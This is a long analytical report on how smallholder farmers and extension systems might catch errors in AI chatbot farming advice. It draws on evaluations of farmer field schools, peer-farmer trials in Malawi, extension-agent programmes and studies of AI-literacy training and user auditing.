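The review gives two figures for the reduction in graduates' pesticide use, and the difference seems to come from a single programme in Ecuador. That programme combined field schools with help in buying supplies or selling crops, and its graduates used about a third more pesticide than other farmers. The other eight evaluations give a reduction of 23%. Including Ecuador lowers it to 17%, which is not statistically significant because the confidence interval includes zero. Results also varied a great deal between programmes, with the largest and most consistent cuts among Asian cotton growers.

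The yield estimate is probably too high. Small studies with disappointing yields appear to be missing from the literature, and studies with weak designs tended to report larger benefits. The number of recommended practices farmers adopted rose by 0.75 standard deviations in studies at high risk of bias and by 0.22 in those at medium risk. One likely reason is that the farmers who attend are already unusual. *Farmer field schools* (Waddington and White, 2014), a summary for policymakers, reports that participants averaged 6.8 years of schooling, against 5.7 in comparison communities. In the few studies that reported membership, 41% of participants belonged to a farming association, compared with 13% of their neighbours who did not attend.

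Farmers' learning is more relevant to detecting AI errors than their harvests are. In three evaluations covering 426 farmers, graduates scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on knowledge tests. That would move an average farmer from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, a small gain for a season of weekly meetings. None of the quantitative studies tested whether graduates had become better at solving problems in general. Lower pesticide use is only indirect evidence of that, because a farmer can spray less by following the 30-day rule without inspecting the crop.

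### The dispute over Indonesia

Indonesia took the method furthest. With World Bank funding, a pilot became a national programme in 1994, and by 1999 more than 500,000 farmers had attended. Early reports were very positive. The programme's own monitoring teams credited it with a 60% fall in pesticide spending up to 1993. Van den Berg's 2004 synthesis of 25 evaluations from several countries, quoted by Waddington and colleagues, found "substantial and consistent reductions in pesticide use" and lasting benefits.

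Three World Bank economists, Feder, Murgai and Quizon (2003), came to a different conclusion in *Sending Farmers Back to School*. They used survey data collected from the same Javanese households in 1991, before any of their villages had a field school, and again in 1999. By then 112 of the households had a graduate, 156 had none but lived in villages with graduates, and 52 lived in five villages that still had no school.

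Their model compares growth rates. For a graduate, leaving out adjustments for household, village and district, it is

change in ln(yield) = α × (seasons before the school) + μ × (seasons after it).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so α and μ are roughly the percentage growth per season before and after training. For neighbours, the rate β replaces μ. Farmers in villages without a school keep the rate α throughout, which makes them a useful comparison. The effect of training is μ − α for graduates and β − α for neighbours. Because the model uses changes over time, constant differences in farmers' skill do not distort it.

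Feder and colleagues found no significant effect on yields or pesticide spending for graduates or their neighbours. Yields fell and pesticide spending rose in both groups and among controls. When the researchers allowed graduates a separate growth rate before training, they found that graduates' yields had already been doing better and their pesticide use had been growing more slowly. In a simple comparison in 1999, that earlier advantage would have looked like an effect of the field school.

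Yamazaki and Resosudarmo (2007), in *Does sending farmers back to school have an impact?*, reanalysed the same data. They pointed out that 57% of graduates had lived for a while in a village with a field school before attending one, and that the earlier model did not count this period as exposure. They also allowed for farmers in the same village influencing each other or sharing conditions. Instead of a single growth rate after training, they estimated an overall gain and a separate trend for each season afterwards. They found a large yield gain for graduates and a smaller one for neighbours, and both gains declined as the seasons passed. Pesticide spending fell significantly in only one of their three models, and their tests favoured a different model.

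Their estimated yield effect is hard to believe. They put the graduates' gain at 48% to 66%, though they warn against reading it as an immediate jump. In the raw averages, graduates' yields fell only about 4 to 9 percentage points less than the controls' yields did. The fading of the gain explains part of the difference between these figures, but it is difficult to separate a gain from its decline with two surveys and five comparison villages.

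The small comparison group also weakens the original finding, since a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. But the data are hard to reconcile with a lasting 60% cut in pesticide spending. Between the surveys, average spending per hectare rose by about 111,000 rupiah among controls and 92,000 among graduates. If both groups had started at the same level, graduates would have been spending at most 17% less than controls by 1999, however low that level was. The national programme most likely did some good for a few years, but much less than its supporters reported.

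### What went wrong at scale

National programmes may simply have differed from the pilots. Feder and colleagues report that money arrived late, so some lessons no longer matched the stage of the rice crop, and that farmers were often absent. Tens of thousands of villages needed trainers quickly, and many of those hired may have been less able than those in the pilots, or less willing to let farmers work things out for themselves. Pesticides also made up less than 10% of the cost of growing rice, so farmers had little to gain from using them better.

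Other countries had similar problems. Waddington and White report that facilitators in one Ugandan project got only one training workshop, and that some in Bangladesh and Kenya taught in the national language when the farmers spoke a local one. In Iloilo, in the Philippines, about a quarter of participants dropped out. Planners in Zimbabwe valued education over maturity and farming experience when choosing facilitators, and the facilitators they chose performed poorly. An AI scheme staffed with computing graduates could have the same problem.

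Waddington and colleagues found no evidence of benefits from national programmes more than two years after training. Only two such programmes, both in Asia, had been evaluated, so this is weak evidence that national programmes must fail. It is still a good reason not to assume that a pilot's results would hold across a whole country.

### Why the skills stayed with the graduates

Planners meant to train only some farmers and expected them to teach their neighbours, which would have spread the cost of the course. In Bangladesh, one study put the cost per farmer at more than ten times that of field days and visits by extension agents. But the neighbours' results in the table are close to zero, and their knowledge did not measurably improve.

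Studies in Indonesia found that many farmers who had not attended a field school knew about integrated pest management but could not learn the skills by hearing about them. A graduate can tell a neighbour that some insects are useful, but recognising them in a wet field takes practice. Graduates also talked mostly to people like themselves. Feder and Savastano, in *The Role of Opinion Leaders in the Diffusion of New Knowledge*, found that Indonesian farmers learned most from leaders who were somewhat, but not much, better off than they were.

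In Cameroon and Kenya, simple practices such as pruning and weeding spread more easily than general principles. Where field school graduates were relatively well educated, neighbouring cotton growers also cut their pesticide use, but the effect shrank within a few years.

By analogy, a simple rule such as "look up every chemical on the official list before you buy it" might spread from a few trained farmers, but skill in questioning a chatbot probably would not. Even the simple rule is at a disadvantage, because farmers tend to adopt what they can see working, and neighbours can't see that someone decided not to spray a herbicide.

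### Does AI-literacy training help people find errors?

Training can lead people to accept fewer wrong answers either by making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones or by making them trust every answer less. Suppose a chatbot gives a farmer 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and she accepts 90% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. She ends up with 81 good answers and 5 bad ones. If a course makes her more suspicious of everything and both rates fall by 20 percentage points, she ends up with 63 good answers and 3 bad ones. She has avoided 2 bad answers but lost 18 good ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad answer harms her more than nine times as much as a good one helps her, which may be true of advice on herbicides but probably isn't true of most advice on when to sow. A trial therefore has to measure how often people accept right answers as well as wrong ones.

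Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned some students in their last year of high school to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial, the text did lead the students who read it to ignore more of the correct suggestions.

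A more practical course gave better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Some attended a two-hour workshop. They discussed faulty answers together, then worked in small groups to predict whether a question would get a good answer, try it, judge the result and revise the question. Two days later, all the pupils worked through six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question for each problem, and half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed.

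Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor questions, compared with 66.7% in the control group. They accepted 74.4% of the good questions, compared with 79.2% in the control group, but this difference could be due to chance. After using a poor question, they asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better final scores. These results look more like improved judgement than general distrust, although the drop in acceptance of poor questions was not statistically distinguishable from the drop for good ones.

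It is encouraging that the workshop resembled a field school. Its pupils practised in groups on real answers, while Puppart and Aru's students only read about the problem. But the two studies differed in too many other ways to show that practice caused the difference in results. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the test, and measured the effect after two days. The workshop also did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, which a farmer with a herbicide plan most needs to do.

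Warnings seem to affect trust more than judgement. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which information about risks lowered people's trust in chatbots for health questions by 0.45 standard deviations, but did not make them more confident overall about when to rely on one. Only people who already knew more about AI gained confidence. Those who knew less lost more trust, and most small users are probably in that group.

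AI-literacy questionnaires are a poor substitute for tests with real errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model in training. They reported higher AI literacy than a control group (55.2 points against 51.4), but trust in AI fell in both groups. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' ratings of their own dealings with AI did not reliably predict how well they handled the chatbot. Longer training does not make people immune to AI errors either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Those who got ChatGPT advice with planted errors reasoned significantly worse about their cases than those who got advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

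None of these participants were farmers, and in agriculture the idea is still mostly a proposal. In *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter*, published by the agricultural research network CGIAR, Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026) argue that farmers and extension officers need a basic grasp of how AI apps work, what they can do and where they fail. They say that putting an existing chatbot into an advice app calls for different skills than building a new one from local soil, climate and farming knowledge. They mainly want to let farmers help design these tools and give developers feedback, and they report no measured effect on anyone's ability to catch a mistake.

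### An illustration: sesame, a chatbot and a pesticide list

The session below is invented, to show how the field school method might work with AI advice.

Twenty sesame growers meet in a member's field in July. The facilitator has brought a phone and the official list of pesticides. Before anyone opens the chatbot, small groups walk the rows, draw the weeds and write down what they would do. They do this first because the chatbot's answer might influence what they notice.

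One member then asks the chatbot how to get rid of the weeds. Another copies the exact question and answer into a notebook, with the date and the name of the app. The group breaks the answer into claims. They can check some by looking, such as a statement that the weeds are mostly grasses. They can check others on the list, such as whether sesame growers may use a product and at what dose. They record a promise that yields will rise by a tenth as something they cannot check that day.

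Suppose the answer is the plan that Wu received. The growers look up haloxyfop-P and fomesafen separately and find fomesafen listed for soybeans but not for sesame. They reject the fomesafen and phone the township technician about the broadleaf weeds. If the technician approves a treatment, they try it on one short strip and check the strip the next week before anyone sprays a whole field.

The facilitator would also need to bring a prepared mix of right and wrong answers, because real errors may be too rare to practise on. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and the group checks one answer a week for 12 weeks, it has a 54% chance of never seeing a mistake. The facilitator could count how many of the prepared right and wrong answers the group accepts at the start and end of the season. She would then know whether the farmers had learned to find errors or had only become more suspicious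 of every answer.

A session like this could help farmers notice an error and trace it to the chatbot, and the notebook would hold most of what a developer needs, but it is unclear whether anyone would send it. Waddington and colleagues set out to collect outcomes on knowledge, farming practices, yields, income, health, the environment and empowerment, but not on whether farmers reported problems to outside organisations. The nearest result comes from one study in Peru, where graduates were about twice as likely as other farmers to give answers such as feeling able to solve problems in the field or comfortable giving an opinion. Such farmers might be more willing to complain to a company, but they might also fix the problem themselves and tell nobody, since field schools aim to make farmers less dependent on outsiders.

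## Peer demonstration: whom people watch and believe

The skills taught in field schools mostly stayed with the graduates, but a method that neighbours can see may spread more easily. In peer demonstration, a farmer tries something new where others can watch, and they copy it if they like the result. This appeals to governments that are short of staff. In Malawi, more than half of extension agent posts were vacant in 2009, and each agent in one study was responsible for about 2,450 households. A scheme for catching AI errors would probably be just as short of staff, so it matters whether a fellow user can persuade people as well as an official can.

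### Officials, lead farmers and ordinary farmers

BenYishay and Mobarak (2014), in *Social Learning and Communication*, compared three kinds of messenger for a new farming method in 168 Malawian villages. In some villages, the extension agent taught the method himself. In others, he trained one lead farmer, a literate and respected person who often had more land than most. In a third group, he trained five peer farmers, whom villagers had nominated as ordinary people. The researchers assigned the villages at random, and 48 got no messenger.

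Half of the messengers could also earn a reward. In the first year, they had to raise villagers' average score on a test about the method by 20 percentage points, and in the second year, use of the method by the same amount. An agent could win a bicycle, a lead farmer a large bag of fertiliser, and each peer farmer a package of legume seeds. The rewards for each village totalled about $80, whichever type of messenger it had.

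In four districts the method was pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold moisture. In the villages without a messenger, only 12% of farmers had heard of it at the start, and 2% knew how big the pits should be. The table shows how many percentage points ahead the villages with a messenger were. The test scores are from the first year and cover both methods in the trial. The figures for pit planting are farmers' own reports from the second year.

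| Messenger | Test score, no reward | Test score, reward | Pit planting, no reward | Pit planting, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension agent | 18 to 20 | 6 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| One lead farmer | 7 to 9 | 8 | about 0 | 6.3 |
| Five peer farmers | 3 | 12 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

Peer farmers who were offered no reward barely learned the method, so they had little to teach. Those who could win a packet of seeds scored about twice as well as similar untrained farmers, and their neighbours took up pit planting more than anyone else's. In the other four districts, where the method was a kind of compost, rewarded peer farmers raised the share of households making compost by 26 percentage points, compared with 19 for rewarded agents and 14 for rewarded lead farmers. Without rewards, no messenger had a detectable effect on composting.

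Oddly, villagers learned much more from extension agents who were not offered rewards than from those who were. J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that only 25 villages had an agent as messenger, with rewards on offer in about half of them. A few unusually good or bad agents could have changed the averages a lot. J-PAL also gives different estimates for pit planting, which rose by 14 percentage points with rewarded peer farmers, 7 with rewarded lead farmers and not at all with agents. Rewarded peers come first in both accounts, but the agents' effect is uncertain.

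Five peer farmers might also do better than one lead farmer because there are more of them. BenYishay and Mobarak chose these numbers so that each approach would cost the ministry about the same. To separate the effect of the messengers' identity from that of their number, they compared large villages with peer farmers to small villages with a lead farmer, which had about as many messengers per household. Rewarded peers still did better, by 23 percentage points. This is good evidence that numbers were not the whole explanation, although large and small villages may differ in other ways.

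### Why similar farmers were more persuasive

Villagers talked more often with lead farmers than with peer farmers, and rated lead farmers higher for trustworthiness and farming skill. But 43% of villagers thought the average peer farmer had a farm about the size of their own, compared with 34% for the lead farmer. Peer farmers were most persuasive when their land and use of inputs were closest to their neighbours', and J-PAL adds that it helped to belong to the same social groups, such as a church.

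BenYishay and Mobarak's model shows why similarity might matter. A farmer is unsure how a new method would suit his own land, and σ² is the variance of his belief. A messenger explains the method with precision ρ, which takes effort to increase, and d is the difference between the messenger's farming conditions and the listener's. After the explanation, the variance falls to

1 / (1/σ² + ρ²/d²).

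The farmer adopts the method if this is low enough. Since ρ and d appear only as a ratio, a messenger whose farm is twice as different has to explain the method twice as precisely to have the same effect. Most villagers have ordinary farms, so an ordinary farmer can win the reward with less effort and is more likely to try.

Villagers rated rewarded peer farmers as more honest and more knowledgeable than unrewarded ones, even though the rewarded farmers stood to gain from persuading them. This was apparently because villagers appreciated the extra effort. The published version of the trial, Benyishay and Mobarak's *Social learning and incentives for experimentation and communication* (2019), also reports effects on the messengers' own use of the methods. When a farmer digs pits on his own land, his neighbours can see the method as well as hear about it.

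People don't always judge messengers fairly, though. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, the researchers encouraged about half of the villages with lead or peer farmers to choose a woman as lead farmer or mostly women as peers. Kondylis and Mobarak, using data on some 4,000 farmers, found that others thought the female messengers less able and paid less attention to what they said. Preliminary results from Mozambique in IFPRI's *Seeing is Believing?* were more encouraging, with women adopting 10% more soil conservation techniques if their village had a female contact farmer. A woman who warns her neighbours about a chatbot's advice may have to overcome the same prejudice among men, but other women may be more likely to listen to her.

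### Training that stopped with the trainee

Mozambique's extension system relies on contact farmers, who are supposed to learn from extension agents and teach their neighbours. Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu (2017), in *Seeing is believing?*, tested whether the system was failing mainly at the step from agent to contact farmer. Every village in the experiment already had contact farmers and access to the same extension network. In the treatment villages, the contact farmers also attended a three-day central course on a new technology.

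The course in Mozambique greatly increased the contact farmers' own use of the technology, but this had little effect on other farmers. This failure differed from the one in Malawi, where unrewarded peers did not learn the method in the first place.

A good course on AI errors could therefore produce local volunteers who check their own chatbots carefully but do little for anyone else. In Malawi, rewards of seeds and fertiliser seem to have solved part of this problem, but the researchers could base those rewards on a test and a visible practice. It would be harder to decide what to reward AI volunteers for. A reward for each complaint would encourage false alarms, and a reward for getting neighbours to use the chatbot would encourage the wrong thing.

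### Why one neighbour may not be enough

Neighbours may also need to hear from more than one person. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021) studied this in 200 villages in three other districts of Malawi for *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* They visited more than 80% of households in every village, asked whom people consulted about farming, and mapped the connections. Extension agents then trained two farmers per village in pit planting. The training was the same everywhere, but the researchers used different methods to choose the two farmers, each in 50 villages.

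| Choice of the two farmers | Average number of contacts | Villages where someone else adopted by year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two well-connected farmers | 17 and 13 | 85% |
| One well-connected, one nearer the edge | 17 and 7 | 73% |
| By location of houses | 9 and 6 | 73% |
| Extension agent's usual choice | 13 and 10 | 54% |

In almost half of the villages where agents chose the farmers as usual, the survey found nobody else using pit planting after three years. It covered only about 24 other households per village and could have missed an adopter or two, but the method had clearly not caught on. Even where two well-connected farmers were chosen, only 11% of the others were using it by then, compared with 7.5% where agents chose as usual, and that difference could be due to chance.

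The researchers' explanation is that learning about a new method takes time and asking questions may be embarrassing, so a farmer won't bother if the answers are unlikely to change his mind. Suppose he thinks pit planting has a 10% chance of being worth the digging, and will dig only if that chance is above 50%. Suppose a neighbour is four times as likely to recommend it if it works as if it doesn't. One recommendation raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or a 31% chance, which is too low, so he has no reason to ask if he knows only one person who has tried the method. A second, independent recommendation raises the odds to 16:9, or 64%, which is enough.

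A rule like this can stop a method from spreading at all. In an example from Beaman and colleagues, two farmers in a network of eight are trained. If hearing from one informed farmer is enough, 70% of the possible pairs will get the message to everybody within two rounds. If people need to hear from two, 40% of the pairs inform nobody else, and even the best pairs reach only three of the other six farmers.

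The survey data fit this theory fairly well. In the first year, farmers who knew both trained farmers were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting than those who knew neither. Knowing only one made almost no difference. In the second year, adoption was 3.9 points higher among those who knew both and 1.2 points higher among those who knew one, but the difference between these figures is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The evidence that farmers need to know two trained neighbours is therefore stronger for learning about a method than for using it.

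The number of contacts cannot explain everything in the table. Farmers chosen by location had fewer contacts than those chosen by agents, yet more of their villages had an adopter. Chance may account for some of this, and the researchers say it is hard to separate their theory from other reasons why well-connected pairs might do better. The safer conclusion is that a scheme should not leave the choice of local contacts entirely to an agent's habits. Mapping every friendship in a village would be too expensive for most programmes, but other researchers have had some success by asking villagers who is good at spreading news.

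### From a maize field to a phone

Pit planting leaves rows of holes that anyone walking past can see, and farmers can repeat it every season. Even so, *Barriers to Social Learning Among Smallholder Farms* (2022), from CDEP, a development economics centre at Columbia University, notes that farmers are often uninformed about how their neighbours farm. In the villages Beaman and colleagues studied, only about 18% of farmers a year reported talking about pit planting with a trained farmer. A chatbot's wrong answer is much harder to see. It may appear once, on one phone, and the phone's owner may delete the chat without knowing the answer was wrong.

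Neighbours may not get the same answer to the same question. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that chatbots increasingly adapt to each user's history, so tests on a system with no memory can miss what real users experience. Cha focuses mainly on answers that users find hurtful or alienating, but advice on herbicides could vary in the same way. A neighbour who asked Wu's question about sesame without first asking his question about rice might have got a different plan.

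The trials also spread advice that was basically right. The ministry had chosen the methods, and pit planting raised yields by an estimated 44% for the farmers trained in Beaman and colleagues' study. Nobody tested whether peers would filter out bad advice. If the ministry had promoted something harmful, the rewarded peer farmers would presumably have spread that effectively too. Their strength was that their farms resembled their neighbours', which helps them judge whether a method suits local soil but not whether the herbicide fomesafen kills sesame.

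Confident peers could therefore spread misplaced trust in a chatbot. Suppose that 5% of its answers are wrong and that users notice one wrong answer in five. If five neighbours each ask ten questions, they will probably get two or three wrong answers between them, but there is about a 61% chance that none of them will notice any. All five would then honestly recommend the app. A farmer who waits to hear from two people before acting would get five endorsements, and waiting would not have made him any safer.

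Their agreement would also be weaker evidence than it looked. The calculation for pit planting assumed that the two recommendations were independent. If two neighbours advise a spray because they asked the same chatbot, the second recommendation adds little evidence, and the farmer's estimate should stay close to 31%. A local intermediary could help by asking each neighbour how they know.

Checking is probably the most promising thing to demonstrate. A farmer can look up a product on the official list at the farm shop, in front of other customers, and do it again next season. Two well-connected farmers who do this would be closer to what worked in Malawi than one volunteer who gives talks about AI. An official may still be the better messenger for an urgent warning about a particular chemical, since people only have to remember the warning. The high test scores in the villages with unrewarded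 agents are some evidence for this, but they vary too much to settle the question.

### Groups of users who audit AI

Some researchers have asked ordinary users to look for AI failures. Auditing an AI system means giving it many different inputs and examining the outputs for faults. In 2021, Shen and co-authors described "everyday algorithm auditing", in which people find problems through normal use. Park, Barreto and colleagues summarise that work in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), writing that users find failures that experts overlook, particularly ones that arise only in certain contexts or from habits of use the experts did not anticipate. Also in 2021, Twitter invited the public to look for bias in its image-cropping algorithm.

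WeAudit, a tool that Deng and co-authors presented in 2025, gives this kind of work more structure. Its users audit programs that generate images from text. They try prompts and inspect the results, reflect on what might be wrong, write a report, and discuss and verify one another's findings. According to Park and colleagues, users in a study lasting several weeks found subtle failures that others had missed, and professionals who work on AI systems considered the reports good enough to act on. Peers check a complaint by discussing it before it goes to the developer, a step that none of the farming trials attempted.

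Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held four workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawaii, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. They give the example of a ChatGPT answer about Captain James Cook, which said that the islanders welcomed him at first, that tensions grew and that his visit "ended tragically" with his death. The answer left out his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. A tester in California could easily miss these omissions.

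The educators designed tools that would trace an answer to its sources, show whether it reflected Western or Hawaiian accounts, and let users flag bad outputs. Besides a link, they wanted a source's genealogy, meaning how the knowledge had been passed down. Zhao and colleagues conclude that auditing should be a task for a community rather than isolated individuals. Their study produced designs but did not measure whether groups catch more errors than individuals. They also note that teachers often lack the time, tools or training to check AI outputs. Farmers in the middle of a season are unlikely to have more time.

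Other groups have found that image generators produce stereotyped pictures of non-Western cultures and represent disabled people poorly. In these examples, and in Hawaii, users found what AI experts missed because the users were experts on the subject. Small users often ask a chatbot because they lack that expertise. Park and colleagues mention books on Amazon, probably written by AI, that told readers to identify wild mushrooms by smell or taste. Specialists in fungi recognised this advice as life-threatening, but the beginners these books are written for might well have followed it. A group of sesame growers could spot a sowing date that made no sense locally and still miss the herbicide.

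User auditors also work in very different conditions from small users. Park and colleagues asked 71 people to try to make a shopping chatbot fail. Only 4% of their attempts succeeded without help, compared with 14.2% when an AI assistant suggested things to try. Auditors with the assistant also explored a wider range of problems. These figures are not error rates for ordinary shoppers, because the auditors were looking for weaknesses. They also had a set task and a website built for reporting, and no crop depended on the chatbot's answers. Small users ask questions because they need the answers, so they have every reason to hope the answers are right.

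The AI assistant also flagged possible failures and drafted reports, and the auditors often accepted its flags and drafts with few changes. Its suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. A village volunteer with a similar assistant might send more reports, but those reports would partly reflect the assistant's judgement rather than the local knowledge that is the main reason to involve the volunteer.

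In a simpler group audit, several farmers would type the same question into their own phones. If a chatbot recommends the wrong herbicide 30% of the time, independently on each phone, five phones have an 83% chance of showing both good and bad answers, and the disagreement would give the group a reason to look further. If it recommends the wrong herbicide every time, all five phones agree and the farmers may feel safer than before. So the comparison can reveal inconsistent errors, but the group still needs a product label or a technician to catch consistent ones.

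It would also give developers better evidence. Park and colleagues interviewed four professionals who deal with AI failures at work. These professionals wanted to know what the auditors had covered and whether a failure could be reproduced. Five screenshots of the same question, with dates and app versions, would show how often the bad answer came up, which Wu's single chat log could not.

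## Extension agents: skill, reach and loyalty

Neighbours can help catch AI errors, but a scheme would probably also rely on paid extension agents, who already visit farms and can phone a specialist. Reporting AI failures would add to their work, so it matters how well they manage their current job.

### The rise and fall of Training and Visit

The World Bank once tried to make agents more reliable by organising their work down to the day. It promoted this system, called Training and Visit, in more than 70 countries between 1975 and 1995, according to Anderson and Feder (2004), in *Agricultural Extension*. (With a third co-author, Anderson, Feder and Ganguly, in *The rise and fall of training and visit extension*, the same two economists later put it at over 50 countries between 1975 and 1998.)

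Agents under the Training and Visit system were supposed to only pass on technical advice. Every two weeks they attended a training session on the messages for the next fortnight. They then visited selected "contact farmers" on fixed days, who were expected to teach the rest of their group. Specialists dealt with problems agents brought back from the field, supervisors checked that the visits took place, and extension staff met researchers once a season. Agents also got better pay and transport.

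Much of this system, as designed, would suit the reporting of AI failures, because a farmer would know when the agent was coming and the agent could take a puzzling case to a specialist. But Anderson and Feder describe several ways the system broke down. Supervisors could check whether an agent had made his visits but not whether his advice was good, and the farmers, who could judge the advice, had no power over him. Agents often had nothing new to say two weeks after their last visit, and farmers lost interest in seeing them so often. The seasonal meetings gave extension staff little influence over what researchers studied.

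The system also needed many more agents, so it cost 25% to 40% more than the ones it replaced. When the World Bank stopped paying, governments went back to their earlier budgets, which were too small to support it. They might have paid more if the benefits had been obvious. One study found higher yields in the Indian state of Haryana after three years, but studies in Pakistan and Kenya found no significant effect over longer periods. Early evaluations in Kenya had reported very high returns, but a later study with better data did not find them.

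Extension in general may still be worth the money. Anderson and Feder cite a review of 289 studies of agricultural research and extension, in which the median rate of return on extension was 58%. They are wary of such figures because an agent's effect on a harvest is hard to separate from the effects of prices, weather and other advice.

Extension's weak link to research is probably the most worrying part of this history for an AI scheme. In most poor countries, extension staff and researchers work for separate organisations that compete for the same budget. Researchers usually have higher status, and their careers depend on what other scientists think of them, so they have little reason to listen to agents. An extension service that cannot get its own country's scientists to act on a farmer's problem may do no better with a software company abroad. But a developer can block a bad answer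 much faster than a plant breeder can produce a new variety, so a report that gets through might bring quicker results.

### How many farmers one agent can see

Davis and colleagues put the recommended ratio at about one extension worker per 500 farmers, but say many countries have closer to one per 5,000. Salaries take most of the budget, which leaves little for field visits or training.

Visit rates in Paraguay, where each agent works with only about 80 farmers, give a rough idea of what these ratios mean in practice. *Information Technology and Government Decentralization* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2021) reports a phone survey in which 27% of farmers whose agents worked under ordinary supervision had received a visit in the previous week, or about 22 farmers per agent. At that pace, an agent working 48 weeks a year could see each of 500 farmers about twice a year, or each of 5,000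 about once in five years. The estimate is probably too high, because the agents supplied the farmers' phone numbers and may have listed the people they saw most.

AI errors could easily outnumber an agent's visits. Suppose that a fifth of her 5,000 farmers ask a chatbot one question a week and that 5% of the answers are wrong. Those farmers would get 50 wrong answers a week, more than twice the number of people she could visit. She would not know which farms to go to, and a visit might come too late. Wu's sesame was dying the day after he sprayed it, so even an agent on the old fortnightly schedule would probably have been too late to stop him. Farmers would need to be able to call or message her before they acted.

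### Details lost on the way to the farm

An agent can correct a chatbot only if she knows the right answer. Niu and Ragasa (2018) tested this kind of knowledge in *Selective attention and information loss in the lab-to-farm knowledge chain*, using pit planting, the method from the Malawian trials. They drew on national surveys from 2016 and 2017 and asked people at each stage of the chain the same six questions: how wide and deep the pits should be, how far apart, how to arrange them, whether to put fertiliser in them, and which kind. Scientists supplied the correct answers.

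In the conference version of the paper, which carries only Ragasa's name, agents got 4.35 of the six details right on average, and none got all six. Lead farmers averaged 3.79 and other farmers 3.69, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the other farmers missed 2.3 details on average, and the agents had already missed about 1.7 of those before they taught anybody.

The small gap at the end of the chain looks better than it is because the survey put these questions only to farmers who had heard of pit planting, which excluded about three quarters of Malawian farmers. The researchers found almost no local clusters of similar answers, which they should have found if farmers had been marked wrong for changing the method for good local reasons.

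Farmers who got advice from government agents scored slightly higher, by about 0.3 of an answer after adjusting for factors such as education and land. Most of the difference was in one detail, the distance between pits. Niu and Ragasa think that both agents and farmers attend to some details and ignore others, as the seaweed farmers ignored pod size. But most of their results are correlations and cannot show how much of the loss is due to poor teaching.

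They suggest a one-page checklist or a short video that stresses the details people usually miss, but they tested neither. The nearest evidence is the seaweed farmers' response to simple tables of their own results. Agents told the researchers that farmers need two to three years of teaching and follow-up to master pit planting, so a checklist may not be enough.

These gaps would cause two kinds of mistake in an AI scheme. An agent who did not know the right width for a pit would miss a chatbot's error. If she had the wrong width in mind, she might "correct" an accurate answer and report a failure that never happened. In both cases she would need the official recommendation to check against.

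Details could also get lost on the way from the farmer to the developer. If an agent remembered a complaint about as well as agents remembered pit planting, she would leave out one or two details in six, possibly including the name of the herbicide. This problem is easier to fix, because she can forward the chat itself.

### Who gets a visit

Anderson and Feder write that agents who cannot see every farmer tend to prefer those with more land and money, who can offer some payment in kind and are more likely to get good results. These farmers also seek out agents more, since advice is worth more to them. Training and Visit made this problem worse by formally selecting contact farmers who were often unlike their neighbours, which made the neighbours less inclined to copy them.

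Agents spend less time with women than with men. Their advice usually goes to the men in a household, and in Uganda households headed by women are less likely to have access to extension. Davis and colleagues report that agents often approach a woman farmer when her husband is present, or leave it to a female colleague. Female colleagues may be scarce. In Dal Bó and colleagues' sample from Paraguay, 71% of the agents were men.

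Unequal visits would distort the evidence about AI failures as well as the help that farmers get. Suppose large farms make up a fifth of a chatbot's users and experience failures as often as small farms, but an agent visits each large farm four times as often as each small one. If she reports every failure she hears about on her visits, half of her reports will come from large farms. A developer reading them might concentrate on crops and machines that most users do not have.

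The known remedies have had mixed results:

- Programmes can use lead farmers to reach people whom agents miss. Malawi adopted this approach nationally, but Ragasa cites surveys in which only 1% to 3% of households reported getting any advice from a lead farmer.
- Training and Visit often replaced individual contact farmers with contact groups. That may have made access fairer, but it did not save the system.
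- Governments can charge large farms for advice and keep the free service for small ones. Anderson and Feder favour something like this, since poor farmers buy little advice when everyone has to pay.
- Women can advise women. The early results from Mozambique on female contact farmers are the best measured evidence for any of these remedies.

### Tracking agents by phone

Paraguay's government suspected that some agents were skipping visits to farmers. In 2014 it began giving agents GPS phones so supervisors could see where they were and how long they stayed. Dal Bó and colleagues randomly chose which local offices got the phones, then called farmers to ask about the visits.

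Tracking raised the share of farmers visited in the previous week by about 6 percentage points, or 22%, with a wide margin of error from roughly 1 point to 11. Visits did not become noticeably shorter, farmers were slightly more satisfied, and the effect was much the same in a second round of calls the following year. Supervisors also received phones but did not visit their own farmers more often, which suggests that the increase came from being watched and that the phone itself helped little.

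Before the draw, the researchers asked supervisors in the larger offices which half of their agents should get phones first. Tracking raised weekly visits by 15 points among the agents they picked, while visits fell by about 4 points among the others, which may be chance. The sample was only 94 agents, but the results suggest that supervisors knew who was working too little, or at least who would respond to tracking. A programme with few phones or little time for checking could benefit from asking supervisors which agents to track.

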